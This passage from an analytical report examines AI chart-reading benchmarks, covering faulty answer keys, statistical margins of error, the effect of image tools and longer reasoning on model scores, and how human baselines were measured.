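ChartQAPro has by far the most faults. Its questions are complicated, and its reviewers' answers initially matched the original answers only two-thirds of the time. Every small model failed the same third of its questions, and GPT-5.2 judged nearly half of those to be faulty, so a question that no model can answer is not necessarily a useful challenge for future models.

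These figures are not full error rates. The researchers never checked a question if even one model matched the key, and a model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Suppose each of 27 models had an independent 5% chance of matching a particular wrong key. The chance that all of them would miss it, so that GPT-5.2 would examine it, is

0.95²⁷ = 0.25.

Three-quarters of such errors would go unnoticed. Conversely, GPT-5.2 may have wrongly flagged some difficult but valid questions as faulty. Joshi and colleagues accepted this risk because they had more than enough questions and preferred to discard doubtful ones.

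If a share *e* of the answer keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − *e*. ChartQAPro has 190 wrong keys, so that model would score 90.2%. If models could not get credit for any of the 335 faulty questions, the highest possible score would be 82.8%. A graduate student who answered 50 sampled questions of each type scored about 85%, so some of the faulty questions may still be answerable.

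Garre and colleagues put the best ChartQAPro score in July at 72%. Faulty questions could account for as many as 17 of the 28 points that the top model missed. On CharXiv, Mythos 5 missed about 111 of the 1,000 reasoning questions, and the 23 faulty questions that Joshi and colleagues found could explain only about a fifth of those misses. The audit supports Surge AI's view that faulty keys cause many of the remaining misses on ChartQAPro, but this would be true of CharXiv only if the screening had missed many more faults than it found.

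The audit did not cover ChartMuseum, but the human results from Tang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many of its answer keys are wrong. The majority of three people disagreed with the key on 7 of 100 sampled questions. The people were probably wrong on some of those 7, so fewer than 7% of the keys are likely to be wrong, unless people often made the same mistakes as the question writers.

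### How much a score depends on the choice of tasks

Garre and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol 20 times on each of Chartography's 100 tasks and report a score of 45.0% ± 1.1 points, with 95% confidence. An interval this narrow can only cover variation between runs, so it shows roughly where the average would fall if they ran the same tasks again.

A different set of 100 tasks, made in the same way, might happen to be easier or harder. To predict a model's score on new tasks, one has to treat the existing ones as a sample. If the model always passed or always failed each task, repeating the runs would add no information and there would in effect be only 100 results. The 95% margin would then be

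1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.098,

or nearly ±10 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol is not quite that consistent, and the published interval makes it possible to estimate by how much. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. A margin of 1.1 points over 2,000 runs implies that the variance within tasks is about

2,000 × (0.011 / 1.96)² = 0.063.

The other 0.1845 comes from differences between tasks, so the margin for new tasks is

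1.96 × √(0.1845 / 100 + 0.063 / 2,000) = 0.085,

or ±8.5 points. Running each task more often would hardly reduce this. Even with unlimited runs, the margin would still be ±8.4. Using 2,000 different tasks once each would reduce it to ±2.2, but paying professionals to write and check them would cost far more than running a model again.

Larger benchmarks have much smaller margins of error. The table applies the simpler formula, with one result per question, to the scores Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.

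| Test | Questions | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning | 1,000 | 88.9% | ±1.9 |
| ChartMuseum | 1,000 | 85.9% | ±2.2 |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 71.6% | ±2.0 |
| Chartography | 100 | 36.0% | ±9.4 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. ChartQAPro often has several questions about the same chart, and a model that misreads the chart may get them all wrong, so its true margin is probably wider. For Chartography's ten healthcare tasks alone, the margin around a score of 45% would be about ±31 points, which makes the score almost useless as a measure of how well a model reads medical charts.

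These margins also apply only to new questions produced by the same process. Chartography kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so its margin does not apply to professional charts in general.

Comparisons between models are more precise than the single scores suggest, because the models answer the same tasks. If a set happens to be hard, it usually lowers both scores. What matters is how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. If that difference has a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin on the average gap is

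1.96 × 30 / √100 = 5.9 points.

Garre and colleagues warn against ranking models whose intervals overlap. But their intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, so two models with clearly separate intervals can still swap ranks on a new set of tasks. In November, the top four models on Chartography scored between 71.0% and 73.4%, a difference of less than three tasks out of 100.

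## Tools, reasoning effort and human comparison

In Surge AI's runs of Chartography, each model received the question and chart in a single message and could not crop or enlarge the image or run code on it. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic published scores on the same 100 tasks with and without such tools. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without them and 83.0% with them.

For the runs with tools, the model had a cropping tool and a container, an isolated computing environment that held the image file and standard software libraries. All models ran at maximum reasoning effort in both conditions, five times each. The table adds two models that Anthropic tested in September. Its last column gives the share of failures that the tools removed, which for Opus 5 is

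(83.0 − 29.6) / (100 − 29.6) = 76%.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0 | 75.0 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 76% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 76% |

Fable 5.1 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points without tools and by 11 with them. The smaller lead may matter more in practice, because with tools Opus 4.8 failed almost twice as often as Fable 5.1 (25.0% against 13.8%).

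### How a model measures a chart

Take the unlabelled version of the invented library chart. To find out how many loans Brook made, a model with tools could

1. crop the area around Brook's bar and enlarge it, which gives the model a second, clearer image;
2. read the numbers on the nearest gridlines, 40,000 and 60,000, and have a program find the pixel rows where those lines run;
3. have the program find the row where the bar's colour begins;
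4. convert that row into loans.

Image files number their rows from the top. If the 60,000 line is at row 150, the 40,000 line at row 250 and the top of the bar at row 245, the bar ends 5 rows above the 40,000 line in a gap of 100 rows, so its value is 41,000. A person reading the chart by eye does the same calculation with estimated distances, but the program counts pixels, so a mistake of one row changes the answer by only about 0.5%. The model still has to specify the type of axis. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the point halfway between 10 and 100 is about 32, rather than the 55 it would be on a linear axis.

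Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which runs a test of scientific images made by the company Handshake AI, includes step-by-step records of models working this way. One image shows a gel with proteins separated by weight and a scale up the side. The task is to estimate the weight of the protein at spot 22, and the correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons.

GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture to four times its size and answered correctly in six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, but took 18 turns. It cropped the image, raised the contrast and converted several positions into weights, getting 53.0 for the printed label "22", 49.7 for the tip of the arrow beside it and 48.7 for the faint spot itself. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, some with grids and reference lines drawn over them, but answered 50 to 70. It had apparently relied on the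 label and the arrow instead of the spot.

Only 13 rows of pixels separate the label from the spot. A program can locate either one precisely, but the model has to identify which one to measure.

### Weak eyesight or hidden ability

Chartography scores may have jumped because tools made up for the models' inability to see the charts in enough detail. Another explanation is that the models could already reason about charts, but their scores without tools didn't reflect this.

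On both explanations, the reasoning came from the model. A cropping tool doesn't supply the rule for flows below the plotted range on a riprap chart, or show which line to follow on a phase diagram, so when Opus 5 passed such a task with tools, it must normally have had that knowledge already. It failed only 17% of its trials with tools, so a lack of professional knowledge cannot explain most of the 70% it failed without them. Garre and colleagues thought that perception was the main obstacle but did not count failures by cause. Anthropic's results are stronger evidence for their view than the examples they gave.

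Anthropic varied the effort setting and found that Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than without them at the same or lower cost. This suggests that the gain isn't due only to the extra computation a model can do by working for many steps with tools.

Tools made little difference on GDP.pdf, another Surge AI test, which has 100 tasks based on professional documents. They raised Opus 5's score from 83.4% to 85.5%, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's score fell from 85.4% to 85.1% with them. These scores had less room to rise than those on Chartography, but tools also removed a smaller share of Opus 5's errors, about an eighth of its missed criteria on GDP.pdf compared with three-quarters of its failures on Chartography. Most of the document tasks presumably depend on finding and combining text, which doesn't require precise measurement.

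The two explanations differ mainly over whether measuring with a program counts as reading a chart. If a model crops and enlarges a region, it still has to see what is in the new image. If it uses a program to find the top of a bar, it needs vision only to pick out the bar. Anthropic supplied both kinds of tool together, so its scores don't show how much each contributed. A run with only the cropping tool would help separate their effects. If cropping alone brought Opus 5 close to 83%, the model's weakness would be in seeing small details. If most of the gain required code, the model would be poor at judging positions even with a clear view.

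Later models have needed the tools less. Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists vision among the areas of improvement. Fable 5.2 scores 73.4% on Chartography without tools, according to its product page, which does not list a score with them. Opus 4.8 needed tools to score about as high. If poor perception was holding the earlier models back, better vision should bring the no-tools scores closer to the scores with tools, as happened here. Better reasoning may also have contributed, as may training on Chartography's public tasks.

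### The model and the system around it

A score without tools supports claims about the model, such as how well it can estimate a value from an image. When the model uses tools, the score measures the whole system, including the tools and the instructions for using them. In principle, such a system could answer some chart questions even if its model could not take images, because a program can search the pixels for colours and edges and report the results as text.

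A hospital or engineering firm would use a model as part of a system, so the score with tools is usually more relevant, provided its software offers similar tools. Garre and colleagues argue that scores below 50% cast doubt on whether models are ready for clinical decisions or engineering review. In July, that doubt applied most clearly to models working from the image alone. Opus 5 failed seven in ten trials without tools. With tools it failed about one in six, which is still a high failure rate for engineering work such as sizing a drain.

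Garre and colleagues encourage anyone who tests a system with tools to also publish its score without them. Comparing the two scores shows how much the system depends on the tools.

*ChartAgent* is an earlier system that decides for each question whether to use tools. It is built on GPT-4o, which first notes the chart's type, axes and legend and whether its values are printed. If they are, or if the question doesn't need a precise value, GPT-4o answers directly. Otherwise it works in up to 15 rounds. In each round it picks a subtask, such as isolating the bars or finding the axis ticks, and calls a program written for it. The program returns its measurements and a marked-up image, which GPT-4o checks for signs of error, such as a bar with a negative height. If the tools keep failing, GPT-4o answers without them.

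The system scored 71.39% on ChartBench, 16 points more than the next-best model in the main comparison. On the unlabelled charts it scored 60.81%, a lead of 17 points. One of the paper's figures must be wrong, though. It puts the share of unlabelled charts at 76.2%, and a system that got 60.81% of those right and every labelled chart right would score only

0.762 × 60.81% + 0.238 × 100% = 70.1%.

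On ChartX, ChartAgent scored 59.69%, less than three percentage points above GPT-4o on its own. Part of the reason for the small gain is that ChartAgent sends labelled charts straight to GPT-4o, so tools cannot help there. But even on unlabelled charts, it scored only 44.16%. Tools therefore do not always bring gains like those Anthropic reported. ChartAgent gave a 2024 model hand-written chart tools, whereas the 2026 Claude models had general-purpose libraries and could write their own code to suit each chart.

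VIALS-AA suggests that even current models with tools are not very reliable. Artificial Analysis ran each of the 161 tasks three times and counted a task as solved only if the model got it right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon did best with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. This is a stricter measure than Chartography's, which averages over all runs. GPT-6 Astra solved about 75% of the tasks at least once, so it got about 12% right only once or twice. Its average over all runs must therefore have been between about 67% and 71%.

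Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but only 45% in all three runs. Users who ran each chart once couldn't easily tell which answers would change on a second run.

More tool use did not necessarily mean better results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were nearly the same, at 60% and 59%.

### Longer reasoning

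Even without tools, a model can also spend more effort on a question by writing more intermediate reasoning before it answers. Garre and colleagues ran 12 models at both a default reasoning setting and a higher one. Eleven scored better at the higher setting, and the median change across all 12 was +4.5 points. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 14.1% to 29.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 21.4% to 31.4%. The exception was Grok 4.5, which fell from 17.3% to 16.7%.

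The changes for Grok 4.5, Grok 4.3 (up 1.2 points) and Muse Spark 1.1 (up 0.8) could be variation between runs, which leaves nine clear improvements. The size of a gain is a poor measure of how well a model uses extra time, because each company defines its own settings. A model that does little reasoning by default has more room to improve at a higher setting.

Higher reasoning effort raises scores much less than tools do. The higher setting raised Opus 4.8's score by 4.6 points, from 11.3% to 15.9%, while tools raised it by 58 points in Anthropic's runs. Extra reasoning is also expensive. Garre and colleagues found that raising the score from about 40% to 45% made each trial cost several times as much. Some models wrote more than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per trial and still scored lower than cheaper models.

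Garre and colleagues write that when a model has misread a chart, longer reasoning often fails to correct the mistake, because the model reasons from the wrong value without rereading the chart. This would limit the gains from longer reasoning.

The evidence for this is their own reading of the models' reasoning, and they do not say how often it happened. The problem also has limits. With the same images and no tools, GPT-5.4's score more than doubled when it used more reasoning, which could therefore fix many of its failures at the default setting. It may have checked a reading against a second gridline or applied a convention it had missed.

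Surge AI could test the explanation using the question writers' lists of values to read from each chart. For each task a model fails at the default reasoning effort, researchers could check whether it repeats the same misreading at the higher effort.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a similar problem. They tested ten open models that reason in writing before they answer, inserting one false sentence at the start of that reasoning. The chart part of the experiment used 1,000 human-written ChartQA questions, and the false sentence misstated a value printed on the chart. For the labelled library chart, it might be "Brook made 31,000 loans." The model then continued the reasoning on its own, with the chart still available.

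The results cover only questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and after a true one, so the models could read these charts well enough to answer. When the inserted sentence carried no information, they still answered 96.0% of the questions correctly on average. When it was false, they answered 69.1% correctly, and in 19.8% of cases they gave the answer that the false value implied. The remaining answers were wrong in other ways or unfinished. Gemma-4-26B recovered from the false sentence 98.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

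This supports the claim that models build on a false reading, and shows that they may do so even when the correct number is printed on the chart. The problem is only partly one of vision. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the chart with its data table, the average recovery rate rose only from 69% to 79%, so the models often built on the false sentence even when all the evidence was text. Replacing photographs with descriptions raised recovery much more, from 50% to 86%.

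Models may respond differently to their own misreadings than to planted ones. A model that confuses two thin lines may confuse them again on a second look, so checking would help less. Starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image" lowered recovery for almost every model, and a model might well introduce its own misreading with that phrase. The ten models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and Gemma's result shows that models of this size can avoid the problem.

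Prompting the models to check their reasoning made them reject true statements as well as false ones. Training them on examples of recovery worked better, and the benefit carried over to a phrasing that wasn't in the examples.

### Comparing models with people

Human scores also depend on who answered and under what conditions. Wang and colleagues report that people scored 80.5% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, 33 points ahead of GPT-4o in 2024. Claude Mythos 5 has since scored 88.9%. The questions were meant to need no specialist training, and DatologyAI's audit found faults in only 2.3% of them, so most human errors were probably slips or misreadings. More time or a second reader might have caught some of them. A model that scores above 80.5% makes fewer mistakes than those participants did, but it doesn't necessarily read charts better than a careful person can.

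The human score of about 85% on ChartQAPro comes from one graduate student who answered 250 questions, 50 from each of five types. The margin of error from the choice of questions is 4.4 points for the overall score and about 10 points for each type. Neither margin accounts for differences between graduate students, which could be larger. On ChartMuseum, individual people's scores ranged from 76% to 96%, a wider gap than the student's lead of about 13 points over Mythos 5.

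ChartMuseum's human score of 93% needs a different caution, because it comes from the majority answer of three people. If three people are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right on

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 94%

of the questions. A fair comparison would use a model's majority answer over several runs, or the average score of one person.

Chartography has no human score. Three experts reviewed each task, but Garre and colleagues describe them as validating the intended reading and checking the accepted range, not as answering the question without seeing the answer key. The test therefore can't show how far models fall short of professionals. Because some accepted ranges are narrow and a multi-part answer earns nothing if one part is wrong, professionals might score well below 100%, as PlotQA's annotators did on that test.

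No one person would be a suitable comparison either, because the tasks are labelled with 12 domains. A clinician who reads growth charts every day may never have seen a riprap chart. Practitioners would have to answer the questions from their own fields, so the human score would come from a panel of specialists, while each model has to answer every question.

The researchers would also have to decide which tools the practitioners could use. An engineer at work can enlarge a chart on a screen, measure it with a ruler and use a calculator. This is closer to Anthropic's runs with tools than to Surge AI's runs without them, although few engineers would write a program to count pixels. Both sides should work without tools if the aim is to compare eyesight, but with their usual tools if it is to decide who should read the charts in an office. The office comparison should also include the time and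 cost of each.

Surge AI could have collected a first human baseline during its review by having the three experts answer each question before seeing the key. This would have given the company 300 professional answers and a measure of how much experts differ when they read the same chart.
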